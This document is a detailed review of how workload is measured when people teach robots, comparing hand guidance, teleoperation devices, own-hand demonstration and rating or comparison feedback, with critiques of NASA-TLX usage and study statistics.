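In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) analysed 711 sets of questionnaire ratings that 20 fighter pilots gave after flying simulated missions. They used principal component analysis, which looks for groups of items that vary together. Mental demand, temporal demand and frustration formed one group, and performance and effort formed another. Physical demand fitted poorly into both, and they recommend leaving it out for simulated missions.

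Dropping the physical demand item would be bad advice for robot teaching, because the pilots' work was hardly physical, with an average rating for physical demand of only 14 out of 100. The average of the other five items had a correlation of 0.98 with the full Raw score, but a high correlation is to be expected because those five items make up five sixths of the score.

The place of frustration is uncertain for another reason. The paper's text describes effort as one of the two highest-rated items, but its table gives effort an average of 41 and frustration 55. If someone accidentally swapped the two labels, effort would belong with mental demand and frustration with performance, which is at least as plausible. The 711 missions also came from only 20 people, so the results may partly reflect the habits of a few pilots.

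Studies in other fields don't settle the question. Mansikka and Virtanen cite research on surgeons in which physical demand and frustration did little to distinguish easier tasks from harder ones. In the typing experiment, by contrast, the NASA-TLX items loaded on a single factor, separate from the other questionnaire's items, though physical demand and performance overlapped least with the rest.

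An item can belong in an index even if it doesn't vary with the others. Rent and food prices both count towards the cost of living, whether or not they rise in the same month. Similarly, sore shoulders are part of the workload of teaching even if they have nothing to do with concentration. But whoever builds the index has to decide how much each item should count, even if they choose equal weights. Hand guidance and teleoperation probably differ in opposite directions on mental and physical demand, so separate ratings are more informative than any average for comparing them.

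### What the form does to the answers

Some differences between scores come from the form itself. *Design Matters* (2025) raises the concern that inconsistent scale designs and rounding may bias results. Taylor's dissertation, *Tipping the Scales* (2026), found that the response format and the rounding method both significantly affected the distribution of ratings. The format could also influence which differences in an experiment were statistically significant.

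Rounding can raise scores. Under NASA's instructions for the paper form, researchers round up when a participant marks the line between two ticks. The ticks are five points apart, so if the marks fall evenly between them, rounding up adds an average of 2.5 points. An on-screen slider that records the exact position adds nothing, so rounding is one more reason scores from different forms aren't directly comparable.

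The reversed performance item can cause larger errors. Taylor found that it contributed to confusion and wrong answers. If a teacher who did well means to answer 20 but marks 80, the Raw score rises by 60 / 6 = 10 points. If one teacher in five makes this mistake, the group average rises by two points. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo saw unusually varied performance ratings in their survey and suspected the same cause. They suggest showing each item's definition on the screen whenever participants have to use it.

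A score also has no natural zero. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 1,173 published scores. Two groups of participants in that review had nothing to do but wait, and their average scores were 12.0 and 14.8. A score of 40 therefore doesn't mean twice the workload of a score of 20, and someone with a low score may have been doing nothing.

### Reaction times, clocks and body signals

*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) shows that ratings, reaction times and body signals often disagree. They should broadly agree if workload is a single state that different instruments can detect. In one study the paper cites, ratings and measurements from five body sensors were largely independent of one another. The paper also describes four simulation studies, with tasks that included operating unmanned ground and air vehicles. Raising the workload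 always increased the ratings and changed at least one body signal, but the pattern of body signals differed for each kind of task.

Workload ratings don't reliably predict performance either. Matthews and colleagues list ten comparisons between workload scores and performance, from studies with 101 to 342 participants. In only four of them did people who reported more workload perform significantly worse. In one study, fairly close to robot supervision, 150 people operated a simulated ground vehicle on a surveillance mission. Those who reported more workload were slightly worse at detecting changes. The correlation was −0.23, so workload ratings accounted for about 5% of the variation in that task. The ratings had almost no correlation with how accurately people dealt with threats (−0.02).

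These weak correlations count against using the score to predict who will make mistakes. They don't show that the ratings are false, because people can maintain their performance by trying harder. On very easy or very difficult tasks, workload can also change without much effect on performance.

A secondary task measures how much attention a person has to spare. While steering a robot, a teacher might have to press a pedal whenever a tone sounds. If the teacher takes 400 milliseconds to respond with one controller and 600 with another, the second probably takes up more attention. Reaction times also have a true zero, so 600 milliseconds is one and a half times as long as 400.

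But the result depends on which secondary task the researcher chooses. According to multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere more if they use the same kind of attention, such as sight. A teacher whose visual attention is fully taken up by watching the gripper may still respond easily to a tone, but responding to a light could disrupt the demonstration. Teachers may also concentrate on the secondary task and neglect the robot, so researchers need to record how well they did both. Even then, the measures may conflict, as rated effort and reaction time did when Koppol and colleagues compared ways of teaching a machine.

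Completion time is easy to collect and doesn't interrupt anyone. Researchers can also use it to estimate time pressure by dividing the time a task requires by the time available. If a correction takes three seconds and the robot will drop a glass in four, the teacher needs 75% of the available time. But a longer time doesn't always mean a harder task, because careful teachers may take longer to give a better demonstration.

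Pupils widen when people make a mental effort, and an eye tracker can record this throughout a task. But pupils also respond strongly to light, so a teacher who keeps looking from a bright screen to a dark workbench will show changes in pupil size that have little to do with workload. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping the lighting constant, which is easier with a simulated robot than in a home kitchen.

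Heart rate is a poor way to compare hand guidance with a joystick because moving a heavy robot arm raises it even when the task takes little thought. Researchers often treat low heart rate variability, meaning little variation in the time between beats, as a sign of high workload, but Matthews and colleagues report that harder tasks sometimes increased variability. In the Purdue dissertation, ratings and reaction times distinguished the easy task from the difficult one, but the average time between heartbeats didn't.

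Brain signals have similar problems. Researchers commonly associate high workload with stronger beta waves, a fast type of electrical brain activity, but in some of the simulation studies these waves weakened when the task became harder. Blood flow in the brain doesn't always rise with workload either. *Cognitive Workload and Workload Transitions Elicit Curvilinear Hemodynamics During Spatial Working Memory* cites earlier findings that link reduced activity in the front of the brain to overload. A low reading could therefore mean that a teacher has very little to do or far too much. Arm and head movements can also disturb the recordings, which is a particular problem when people move a robot by hand.

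None of these measures is accurate enough to check the ratings against. Mansikka and Virtanen consider questionnaires as sensitive, valid and reliable as physiological measures for fighter pilots, especially in simulators. Matthews and colleagues doubt what workload scales measure, but accept that they have been useful for comparing interfaces and identifying dangerous levels of demand. For robot teaching, the choice of measure depends on the purpose. Reaction times are more relevant to whether a supervisor could watch a second robot, while ratings are probably more relevant to whether that person would agree to return the next day.

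### What a sound study would report

Babaei and colleagues propose a checklist for studies of mental workload. Researchers should define workload, explain why they are measuring it and describe any changes to the questionnaire. They should also specify the scale, the medium and whether they used weights, and decide in advance whether to analyse the overall score or the separate items. Babaei and colleagues also want them to publish the questionnaire, the anonymous answers and the analysis code. With those answers, readers could calculate whichever average the study left out, weighted or unweighted, or check whether someone had forgotten to reverse the performance item.

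A study of teachers' workload should also justify its sample size. If each person tries both methods, a rough formula for the number of participants is:

n ≈ 7.85 × (s / d)²

Here d is the smallest difference in scores that would matter in practice, and s is the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. The formula gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d at the usual 5% threshold. If s is 20 points, a study needs about 32 people to detect a difference of 10 points and about 126 to detect a difference of 5. With the Bonferroni correction for six separate items, a study needs about 49 people instead of 32 to detect a 10-point difference.

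Many robot-teaching studies are much smaller than this. Under the same assumptions, a study with 14 people, like Smith and colleagues' test of correction methods, would need a difference of about 15 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller studies can still reveal large differences or equipment problems, but they can't show that two methods are equally demanding.

The results should include the average and spread of each of the six items for each method, as well as how each person's ratings differ between methods. Two methods might both have an average frustration rating of 50 because everyone found them equally annoying, or because half the teachers hated one and half hated the other. A designer would respond very differently to these two cases. Babaei and colleagues recommend statistical tests that use the order of the ratings, or models designed for ordinal data, rather than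 tests that assume equal steps between ratings.

Order effects can distort the scores because people become more skilled, tired or bored during an experiment. If everyone tries the joystick first and hand guidance second, practice alone could make hand guidance look easier. With two methods, the usual solution is to have half the participants start with each. Four methods require at least four different orders, arranged so that each method comes first, second, third and last equally often.

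Balancing the order removes the effect of practice only if practice with each method helps about equally with the other. Trying hand guidance first might teach people how the arm moves and make the joystick much easier afterwards, while trying the joystick first might not help with hand guidance. Researchers should therefore report the scores separately for each order. They can also compare only the ratings each person gave their first method, which no other method could have affected, although this leaves half as many people per method. The typing experiment found no effect from an unrelated memory task, but two ways of controlling the same robot are much more likely to influence each other.

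Finally, a study should report a confidence interval for the difference between methods, especially when the difference isn't statistically significant. Suppose 14 teachers rate the workload of a joystick an average of four points higher than that of hand guidance, and the standard deviation of their individual differences is 20 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7.5 to 15.5. The joystick could be considerably more demanding or somewhat less demanding, so reporting that the two methods involve the same workload would be a mistake.

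## Which way of demonstrating a task to a robot demands the most?

People usually find it more demanding to steer a robot with a control device than to guide its arm by hand, and more demanding to guide the arm than to do the task themselves. The most direct evidence for this order comes from an experiment in *Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations* (2019), in which 24 people demonstrated the same tasks in four ways. They stacked foam blocks and then large Lego blocks, which they had to align and snap together.

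Participants gave some demonstrations with their own hand, wearing a glove that a motion-capture system could track. For others, they used tongs with built-in sensors, which pinch an object much as a robot's gripper does. They also guided a robot arm by hand and steered the same arm with a virtual-reality controller while standing out of its reach. The order of the methods varied from person to person, and everyone filled in Raw TLX after each method.

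| Method | Time for both stacking tasks | Raw TLX (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Own hand | 44 s | 17.4 |
| Tongs | 73 s | 24.0 |
| Guiding the arm by hand | 319 s | 47.5 |
| Virtual-reality controller | 715 s | 64.2 |

The difference in workload scores between the hand and the tongs is not statistically significant, but all the other differences are. Participants found guiding the arm physically strenuous. They found steering it mentally demanding, possibly because they had to keep working out how their movements corresponded to the robot's.

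The participants were all between 21 and 27 and used only one model of robot arm, so the scores may not apply to other people or robots. But the same people rated every method, which is rare in later work. Most later experiments leave out one end of this range, so hand guidance looks easy in some and hard in others.

### Guiding the arm or steering it

Moving every joint of a robot hand into place would be very fiddly, so the interface in *DexDirect* splits the work between the teacher's two hands. The left hand pulls the robot's arm by a handle. The right hand moves above a webcam, and the robot's fingers copy it. Ten people new to the system compared it with two others in which they steered the arm without touching it. With TeleDex, the arm follows a smartphone the teacher moves through the air, and with AnyTeleop, it follows the teacher's hand, which a camera tracks. The robot's fingers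 worked the same way in all three.

Participants pulled a block out of a Jenga tower, unplugged a USB connector, moved a cube from a turntable, wiped a word off a whiteboard and typed three letters on a keyboard. They had three minutes for the Jenga task and two for each of the others. They produced 481 successful demonstrations with DexDirect, 151 with TeleDex and 28 with AnyTeleop. Nobody wiped the whiteboard or typed the letters successfully with AnyTeleop. Participants struggled to control how close the robot's hand was to the whiteboard, and the robot responded so late that short key presses often registered several times.

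AnyTeleop had the highest average raw TLX score, at 3.81, followed by TeleDex at 3.08 and DexDirect at 2.01. DexDirect was rated lower than TeleDex for mental demand (1.77 against 3.19), effort (2.17 against 3.40) and frustration (1.47 against 2.79). DexDirect did worse only on physical demand, at 3.23 compared with 2.72 for TeleDex and 2.62 for AnyTeleop.

Lower mental demand explains only part of DexDirect's advantage. The six ratings behind each Raw score add up to about 12.1 for DexDirect and 18.5 for TeleDex, a gap of 6.4. Mental demand, effort and frustration add 4.0 to this gap, and physical demand reduces it by 0.5. The remaining 3.0 or so must come from temporal demand and performance, an average of about 1.5 each, which is close to the difference in mental demand. People who have two minutes for a task and keep failing at it will probably feel rushed and unsuccessful, however much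 thought the controls require.

The p-values contain some information about individual participants. They come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the difference between each person's two scores.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring which interface they favour.
3. Add up the ranks of the differences that favour each interface.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce sums at least as lopsided.

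The paper's p-value of 0.00195 means that all ten participants rated DexDirect as less demanding than AnyTeleop. If the two interfaces were equally demanding, each participant's ratings would be equally likely to favour either one, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns for ten people. All ten favour the same interface in only two of these patterns, one for each interface. A two-sided test counts both, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.00195.

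For TeleDex, the p-value was 0.01953, or 20/1,024. Only one or two people can have rated TeleDex as less demanding, and their margins were not among the largest. These p-values reflect how consistently participants found DexDirect easier, but not how much easier they found it. Ten people who all found DexDirect only slightly easier would also have produced a p-value of 0.00195.

A second comparison found a similar pattern with simpler equipment. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, eight people taught a robot arm to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a contact point with a measuring probe, and wrap a cable around a fixture. They guided the arm by hand, steered it with a gamepad's joysticks, or used hand gestures in front of a sensor. With gestures, the arm followed a person's hand only while the hand was closed, so they could open it and move it back without moving the arm. The times below come from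 the paper's results table and differ slightly from those in its text.

| Task | Hand guidance | Joystick | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
| Probe | 19.5 s | 39.2 s | 41.6 s |
| Cable | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |

On a scale from 1 to 7, mental demand averaged 1.71 for hand guidance, 3.86 for the joystick and 3.71 for gestures. Frustration was also lowest for hand guidance, at 2.14, compared with 3.57 for the joystick and 3.00 for gestures. The joystick had the lowest physical demand, at 1.57. Everyone who answered chose hand guidance as the easiest method, but two people would rather use gestures in future.

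These ratings probably come from only seven people. An average of 1.71 is possible with seven whole-number ratings that add up to 12, but not with eight ratings. All the other averages in the questionnaire results are also multiples of one seventh. With so few people, one unusual participant could noticeably change an average, and the paper describes its questionnaire results as exploratory.

*A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (Stepputtis, Bandari and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that used the weighted version of NASA-TLX. The task was to fit a bracket held by two robot arms over four pins. Eight people either moved the bracket and arms by hand or steered the bracket with a 3D mouse while both arms followed. The weighted scores averaged 30.88 for hand guidance and 59.33 for the 3D mouse, and demonstrations took about 14 and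 44 seconds, respectively. Participants weighted the items themselves, so the advantage of hand guidance doesn't depend on weighting physical demand the same as the other items.

The performance scores are hard to interpret. They were higher for the 3D mouse, which Stepputtis and colleagues took to mean that people felt more successful with it, despite their frustration. On the standard form, however, a higher score means that a person felt less successful, which would fit the longer times and the frustration better.

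Hand guidance also seems easier to learn. Li and colleagues let participants practise until they felt confident, and participants needed less time with hand guidance than with teleoperation.

### Doing the task without the robot

Guiding a robot arm by hand was harder than drawing directly with a marker in *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (Maric, Zoric and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 24 people joined dots on a whiteboard with straight lines, using a marker tracked by a motion-capture system and pushing a robot arm that held the marker. Each person used each method twice, once with a marker that left a trace and once with one that didn't. Half started with the marker in their own hand and half with the robot.

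Drawing by hand was about eight times as fast on average as pushing the robot's arm, and its overall Raw TLX score was about half as high. The hand-drawn lines were also closer to the ideal path. When people pushed the arm, they pressed harder and less evenly, and the marker often left the board and had to be brought back.

The performance item was the only one that didn't clearly favour drawing by hand. Maric and colleagues suspect that some participants answered as if giving school grades. In local schools, 5 is the best grade and 1 the worst, but on the questionnaire a low number meant good performance. If people felt more successful when they drew by hand, this mistake would have raised their workload score for that method, so the real difference in workload may have been larger.

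This result is consistent with the studies in which hand guidance was the easy option. In the block-stacking experiment, hand guidance scored 47.5, which was 30 points worse than using one's own hand and 17 points better than using the controller. The same hand guidance would have seemed demanding if researchers had compared it only with using one's own hand, and easy if they had compared it only with the controller.

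How demanding it seems to guide a robot arm by hand depends on the alternative. Most adults have drawn lines since childhood, so they have almost nothing to learn when they use a pen. A robot arm adds weight, friction and joints that don't bend like a person's. But guiding the arm doesn't require the teacher to translate each movement into commands, as a joystick does. The ratings may exaggerate both differences, because hand guidance could feel worse after a pen than after a joystick.

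Demonstrating a task with one's own hand is easy, but it can leave more work for the engineers, who have to turn the recording into a movement the robot can make. People do things with their fingers that a simple gripper can't. In the block-stacking experiment, most people using their own hand flipped a block over between their fingers, while people using the tongs had to turn their whole arm, as the robot would. The tongs produced movements that were easier for a robot to copy, without a clear increase in workload.

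Tracking can also add to the teacher's work. In *Versatile Demonstration Interface* (2024), nine people, most of them from manufacturing, rolled modelling clay over a mould with a tool they could detach and use by hand, use to guide the robot while it was attached, or steer with a 3D mouse. Six ranked the detached tool first, three preferred hand guidance, and nobody chose the 3D mouse.

However, a camera on the robot had to see markers on the detached tool. Some people learned to tilt the tool towards the camera, while others concentrated on the clay and ignored the warning beeps. When the camera got stuck in a poor position, they became frustrated trying to get it back. The marker study and the block-stacking experiment avoided this problem by using motion-capture systems, which few factories or homes have. The low workload of demonstrating by hand therefore depends partly on equipment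 that can track the hand without the person's help.

### Exchanging physical demand for mental demand

Teleoperation is less physically demanding for the teacher than hand guidance, but more mentally demanding. This pattern appears in the ratings for DexDirect, in the comparison of hand guidance with a joystick, and in what participants reported after stacking blocks. Switching from TeleDex to DexDirect raised physical demand by 0.5 points but lowered mental demand by 1.4.

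Weighting the items wouldn't reverse this result, because all five items other than physical demand favoured DexDirect. Even if everyone had given physical demand the maximum weight, the group averages would still have favoured DexDirect, so the choice between Raw and weighted scores matters less here than in the dishwasher example.

Teleoperation may be mentally demanding largely because the teacher moves a hand in one place while watching a gripper move in another, perhaps from a different angle. *DEX-Mouse* includes a test of this idea with eight people and three hand controllers. Participants either wore the robot hand on their own forearm or used it on a separate robot arm. The tasks were moving a ball, putting a nail in a hole and hammering a nail.

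Workload was lower when participants wore the robot hand. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.44 to 1.24 points on a seven-point scale, equivalent to roughly 7 to 21 points on a 100-point scale. Participants wearing the hand also succeeded in 76% of attempts instead of 46%, and their successful attempts took 11 seconds instead of 19. The gap in success was widest (55% against 11%) for the nail and the hole, where a small error in position is enough to cause failure.

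This fits the idea that translating movements from one place to another is tiring, but the separate arm also responded less directly than the participant's own arm, because it had to calculate and carry out each movement. DexDirect's results are similarly hard to interpret. Its handle removes the translation and the delay, and also lets the teacher feel when the robot touches something, so the experiment can't show which of these made the work easier.

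In the marker study, demonstrating with one's own hand was less physically and mentally demanding than hand guidance. A method that doesn't require the teacher to move the robot can therefore reduce both kinds of demand instead of trading one for the other.

The value of the exchange probably also depends on how long people work. In the DexDirect experiment, each person did 11 minutes of timed work on each interface, plus a minute of practice before every task. That left little time for sore shoulders to develop, but confusion about the controls is likely to be worst in the first few minutes. In the block-stacking experiment, people got faster at guiding and steering the arm over just eight practice trials, while they were fast with their own hand and the tongs from the start.

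Short experiments with beginners could therefore make hand guidance look better than it would to someone who does it all day. One of the manufacturing experts made a similar point, and valued teleoperation for avoiding the fatigue of repetitive manual work. The DexDirect paper concludes that its trade-off is worthwhile for repeated data collection, but this conclusion needs testing over hours rather than minutes. DexDirect's arm is fairly small and carried only 0.75 kg, so a larger arm would make such a test harder still.

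### Choosing between control devices

A virtual-reality controller makes the gripper copy the teacher's hand, while a 3D mouse sets the gripper's direction and speed. Which is easier depends on the movement.

Aoki and Itadera (2026), in *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces*, asked 23 people to use a robot arm to press a ring of buttons and to turn a ring of knobs by half a turn each. Participants used a virtual-reality controller and a 3D mouse, with three minutes per task on each device, after an earlier session to get used to both. They pressed more buttons with the controller but turned more knobs with the 3D mouse. To press a button, they only had to reach for it. Turning a knob with the controller took large wrist movements or several smaller turns, while a small, steady twist of the 3D mouse was enough.

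The weighted workload scores followed the same pattern only for the knobs, where the 3D mouse was significantly less demanding. For the buttons, the scores did not differ significantly, even though people did much better with the controller. On the separate items, the controller was more physically demanding in both tasks, but for the buttons the 3D mouse was more frustrating and left people less satisfied with their performance. These differences partly cancelled out in the overall score, which helps to explain the result for the buttons.

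An employer's choice of device for the buttons might depend on whether they care more about avoiding sore wrists or annoyed workers. However, Aoki and Itadera didn't correct the item results for multiple comparisons, so the differences on individual items are less certain than the result for the knobs.

The virtual-reality controller's advantage can be even larger in tasks that need fast movements. *Static Is Not Enough* (Zhou, Hou and Baraka, 2026) tested the same two types of device with 25 people. Success rates didn't differ significantly in two tasks that people could do slowly. Flipping an object in a pan takes a sudden flick of the wrist, and people succeeded in 31% of attempts with the controller and in none with the 3D mouse, which turned the flick into a smooth movement. They managed to pull a sheet of paper from under a bottle without disturbing the bottle in 51% of attempts with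 the controller and 33% with the 3D mouse.

Raw TLX scores were also lower for the controller than for the 3D mouse, at 2.87 against 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 31 against 49 on a scale from 0 to 100. Only physical demand was slightly higher for the controller, probably because people had to hold it up. But everyone used the controller first, for safety reasons, so tiredness may have raised the scores for the 3D mouse, or practice may have lowered them.

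Several differences between the two studies could explain why they disagree about overall workload. Zhou and colleagues collected one set of ratings per device, after all four tasks. Two of those tasks required speed, and none consisted of repeated turning. Their participants also had only a short training task and a minute to explore each new task, whereas the people who pressed buttons and turned knobs had already completed a full session. The 3D mouse might feel much better after some practice.

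Smartphones are attractive because most people already own one. *COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared them with keyboards, 3D mice, and virtual-reality headsets with handheld controllers. Twelve people each used two devices to teach a simulated robot four tasks, such as putting a mug away and assembling three parts. They had to produce five successful demonstrations of each task.

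| Device | Average time | Attempts restarted | Comfort (1–5) | Would use again (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | 30.0 s | 29% | 4.50 | 4.33 |
| Virtual-reality headset | 25.6 s | 42% | 4.33 | 4.17 |
| 3D mouse | 31.1 s | 34% | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Keyboard | 46.5 s | 38% | 3.33 | 3.17 |

The headset was fastest, but people had to restart more often with it. They rated smartphones highest for comfort and for willingness to use the device again. These ratings are encouraging for collecting demonstrations over the internet, and Agarwal and colleagues later collected more than 6,700 with smartphones in nine countries.

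The experiment is a weak comparison of workload, though. Each device had only about six users, and the difference in comfort between phone and headset amounts to one point on one person's rating. People prone to motion sickness didn't use the headset, which probably improved its ratings. The participants also filled in NASA-TLX, but the paper has no significance tests for the differences between devices. Steering by phone also takes some effort despite its comfort ratings, as the physical demand ratings in the RoboTurk study showed.

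The same experiment suggests that training can matter as well as the device. Half the participants first practiced moving the gripper to targets and tracing lines. They then finished the tasks faster and restarted less often than the other half, and both differences were statistically significant. Using a smartphone after poor training might therefore be more work than using a 3D mouse after good training.

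A virtual-reality headset can also add to workload. Zhou and colleagues used theirs only to track the controller, and participants watched the real robot. *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (2025) tested four combinations of equipment for a robot that can also move around. Workload was higher with the two that used a headset as the display than with the two that used screens. "Virtual reality" in a paper's title can therefore refer to a handheld device, a display in front of the eyes, or both, and the results for one don't apply to the other.

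The robot also affects the ratings. In *Breaking Down the Barriers* (Audonnet, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), 74 people stacked cubes for ten minutes. In the UK, 37 people controlled one robot arm with a sensor glove and another with a virtual-reality controller. In Japan, another 37 controlled a third arm with a virtual-reality controller. The glove had the highest physical demand, which Audonnet and colleagues attribute to people having to hold their hand flat and stretched.

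But the arm that people controlled with the glove also had the shortest reach and a weak gripper that sometimes let cubes slip. People built an average of only one tower with it, compared with about three and ten with the other arms. Mental demand was similar for the glove and the controller in the UK, but lower for the controller in Japan. The type of device can't explain that pattern. The Japanese participants used a steadier robot arm than the British users of the controller and reported more experience with robots, and either difference could have made the task easier.

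### Which results are likely to hold up

Hand guidance was less demanding overall than teleoperation in four experiments, with 24, 10, 8 and 8 participants. The experiments used different robots, tasks and control devices, and only one used weighted scores. Their agreement is more convincing than any of the three small experiments alone. All four tested people for short periods, so the result may not apply to experienced operators who work full shifts.

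Two experiments with 24 people each found that demonstrating a task with one's own hand was less demanding than guiding the robot's arm, and rankings by manufacturing experts agree. The differences were large, but the tasks were simple and people could do them without watching a robot. There is less evidence for heavy or delicate work in which the teacher needs to know what the robot can reach.

The most consistent finding about control devices is that a virtual-reality controller is more physically demanding than a 3D mouse. This was true in both direct comparisons, although the difference was small in one. No device had the lowest overall workload in every task. How well joysticks worked also depended on the task. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, the robot successfully repeated 99% of joystick demonstrations of picking up a peg, compared with 88% for hand guidance, because the gripper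 could approach from above with little turning. Hand guidance did slightly better for the probe and the cable.

The other results mostly come from single experiments. Only one group of about seven people rated hand gestures, and about six people rated each device in the smartphone comparison. A much larger study found high physical demand for the sensor glove, but the glove was used with only one short robot arm and one weak gripper. Someone choosing equipment would learn more by having a few future operators try two devices on the actual task, in a balanced order and for at least an hour per device.

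## Do ratings, comparisons and critiques cost less than demonstrations?

To judge a robot's attempt, a person has to watch it, remember it and decide what was good or bad about it. Entering the score then takes one press of a button, while demonstrating means carrying out the whole task, so many researchers assume that judging is the easier way to teach. For example, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) write in *How Much Progress Did I Make?* that high-quality feedback can be much easier to give than a high-quality demonstration.

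*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared demonstrating with three kinds of judgement in an online experiment with 144 people. Participants rated one kind of judgement as the hardest of the four inputs and demonstrating as among the easiest.

### Four kinds of input

Koppol and colleagues divide the ways of teaching a machine into four groups, according to what the teacher sees and gives back. In showing, the teacher has nothing to respond to and gives a complete demonstration. In categorising, the teacher sees one attempt and gives it a label, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In sorting, the teacher sees two or more attempts and puts them in order. In evaluating, the teacher sees one attempt and responds to parts of it, by correcting them or marking them as good or bad. Other researchers use "evaluative feedback" more broadly, to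 include ratings and comparisons.

The groups also differ in how many answers the teacher can choose from. Suppose an attempt lasts ten steps, and the machine has four possible actions at each step:

| Input | What the teacher sees | What the teacher gives | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Nothing | A complete attempt | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| Categorising | One attempt | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 2 |
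| Sorting | Two attempts | An order | 2 |
| Evaluating | One attempt | A mark on any of its steps | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |

Koppol and colleagues expected mental load to rise with the number of possible answers and the amount the teacher has to provide. If only these two factors mattered, demonstrating would be by far the hardest.

### Landing a spacecraft and captioning photographs

Every participant gave four kinds of input, five times each, in an order that varied from person to person. Half of them worked with a lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land upright between two flags. They flew it with the keyboard, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a video of an attempt, chose the better of two videos, and used a slider to mark the best part of a video. The other half worked with photographs. They typed a one-word caption, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a caption, chose the better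 of two captions, and selected the parts of the picture that best justified a caption.

After each kind of input, participants rated their mental effort and answered the frustration question from NASA-TLX, both on nine-point scales. Koppol and colleagues left out the other five NASA-TLX items to avoid tiring people, so there is no overall workload score. As a secondary task, participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink.

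| Measure | Lunar lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | Highest for marking the best part; higher for comparing than for thumbs | Highest for marking the best part |
| Frustration | Highest for marking the best part | Highest for marking the best part |
| Time to answer | Longest for marking the best part | Longest for marking the best part |
| Reaction to the circle | Slower when demonstrating than when giving thumbs | Fastest when marking the best part |
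| Favourite input | Demonstrating | Giving thumbs |
| Least favourite input | Marking the best part | Marking the best part |

Ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between demonstrating and giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback in either task. Koppol and colleagues suspect that people take mental shortcuts. Someone flying the lander doesn't consider a million possible flights, and someone captioning a photograph doesn't consider every word they know. The number of possible answers is therefore a poor guide to effort when a person can produce a good one without considering the others.

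Participants couldn't use that shortcut when marking the best part. It is easy to tell whether the lander crashed, but harder to tell which two seconds of the flight were best, or which part of a photograph identifies it as a library. Participants were also less confident in these answers than in their demonstrations. Some of the effort and frustration may have come from looking for a right answer when there wasn't a clear one.

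The experiment is strong evidence that a smaller input isn't always easier to give. It is weaker evidence about robots, because a demonstration took only a few key presses or a single word, and nobody had to push a heavy arm or work out how a joystick moves a gripper. Flying the lander is also rather like playing a video game, which may be why people liked it best. Koppol and colleagues used only one form of evaluating, so their result doesn't apply to corrections, which their scheme puts in the same group.

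### Quick reactions during the hardest input

In the captioning task, the reaction times contradict the ratings. Participants reacted to the pink circle significantly faster while marking parts of a photograph than while giving any other type of input. On their own, the reaction times would suggest that marking required the least attention.

Koppol and colleagues point out that marking also took the longest, which may have given people more opportunities to respond to the circle. Someone selecting parts of a still photograph can look away between clicks, while someone typing a single word is busy for the few seconds it takes. Koppol and colleagues also acknowledge that unknown factors may affect how much effort people think they are making.

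The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Marking also took the longest in the lander task, but it did not produce significantly faster reactions there. The difference might be that people can take their time with a photograph but not with a moving video. In the lander task, demonstrating slowed people's reactions compared with giving thumbs, although they did not rate it as significantly more effortful. They were flying with the keyboard and had to press another key for the circle, so the delay may reflect busy hands as well as mental load.

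For captions, a designer who looked only at reaction times would have picked the input that participants liked least.

### Choosing between movements instead of guiding the arm

With a real robot arm, judging is clearly less physically demanding than demonstrating. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares NASA-TLX ratings from two groups of 12 people. One group answered preference queries, in which a robot asks the teacher to choose between alternatives. The other group, from an earlier experiment, corrected a robot by guiding its arm through new demonstrations. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for hand guidance. Overall workload was also lower for the queries, at 17.4.

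If the overall score is a plain average of the six items, the 27.9-point gap in physical demand lowers it by about 4.7 points (27.9 / 6). Any remaining difference must come from the other five items.

The paper reports no evidence that the queries were more mentally demanding than hand guidance. But the groups were too small to rule this out. When each person tries only one method, each group needs twice as many people as the formula for paired ratings gives:

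n ≈ 15.7 × (s / d)²

With 12 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was about 23 points or more. The two groups also took part in different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap.

The 12 people who answered the robot's queries did so both with and without explanations, and reported significantly less workload with explanations. The comparison with hand guidance used only the sessions with explanations. This is fair in one respect, because the people who guided the arm also received explanations, but queries without explanations might not have the same advantage.

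### Scores, progress and pairs

Even if judging takes less work than demonstrating, a researcher still has to decide which kind of judgement to ask for. Yu and colleagues tested a rating they call progress, in which the teacher estimates how much of the task is complete on a scale from 0 to 100. The usual alternative is a scalar rating, which scores how well the robot is doing.

Two groups of 20 people watched the same videos of a robot reaching, pouring and spinning. One group gave ten progress ratings for each task, and the other gave ten scalar ratings. Both then filled in NASA-TLX, and none of its six items differed significantly between the groups (all p-values were above 0.45). The average times, 22 minutes 3 seconds for progress ratings and 23 minutes 10 seconds for scalar ratings, did not differ significantly either. With 30 ratings per person, both methods took about 45 seconds per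 rating, and people probably spent most of that time watching the videos.

Yu and colleagues conclude that progress requires no extra workload, which is a slightly stronger claim than their data support. They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. A factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis, and a factor of 0.3 means that the results were about three times as likely if the two kinds of rating were equally demanding as if they were not. The factors for the six items lay between 0.3 and 1, so the evidence for equal workload is weak.

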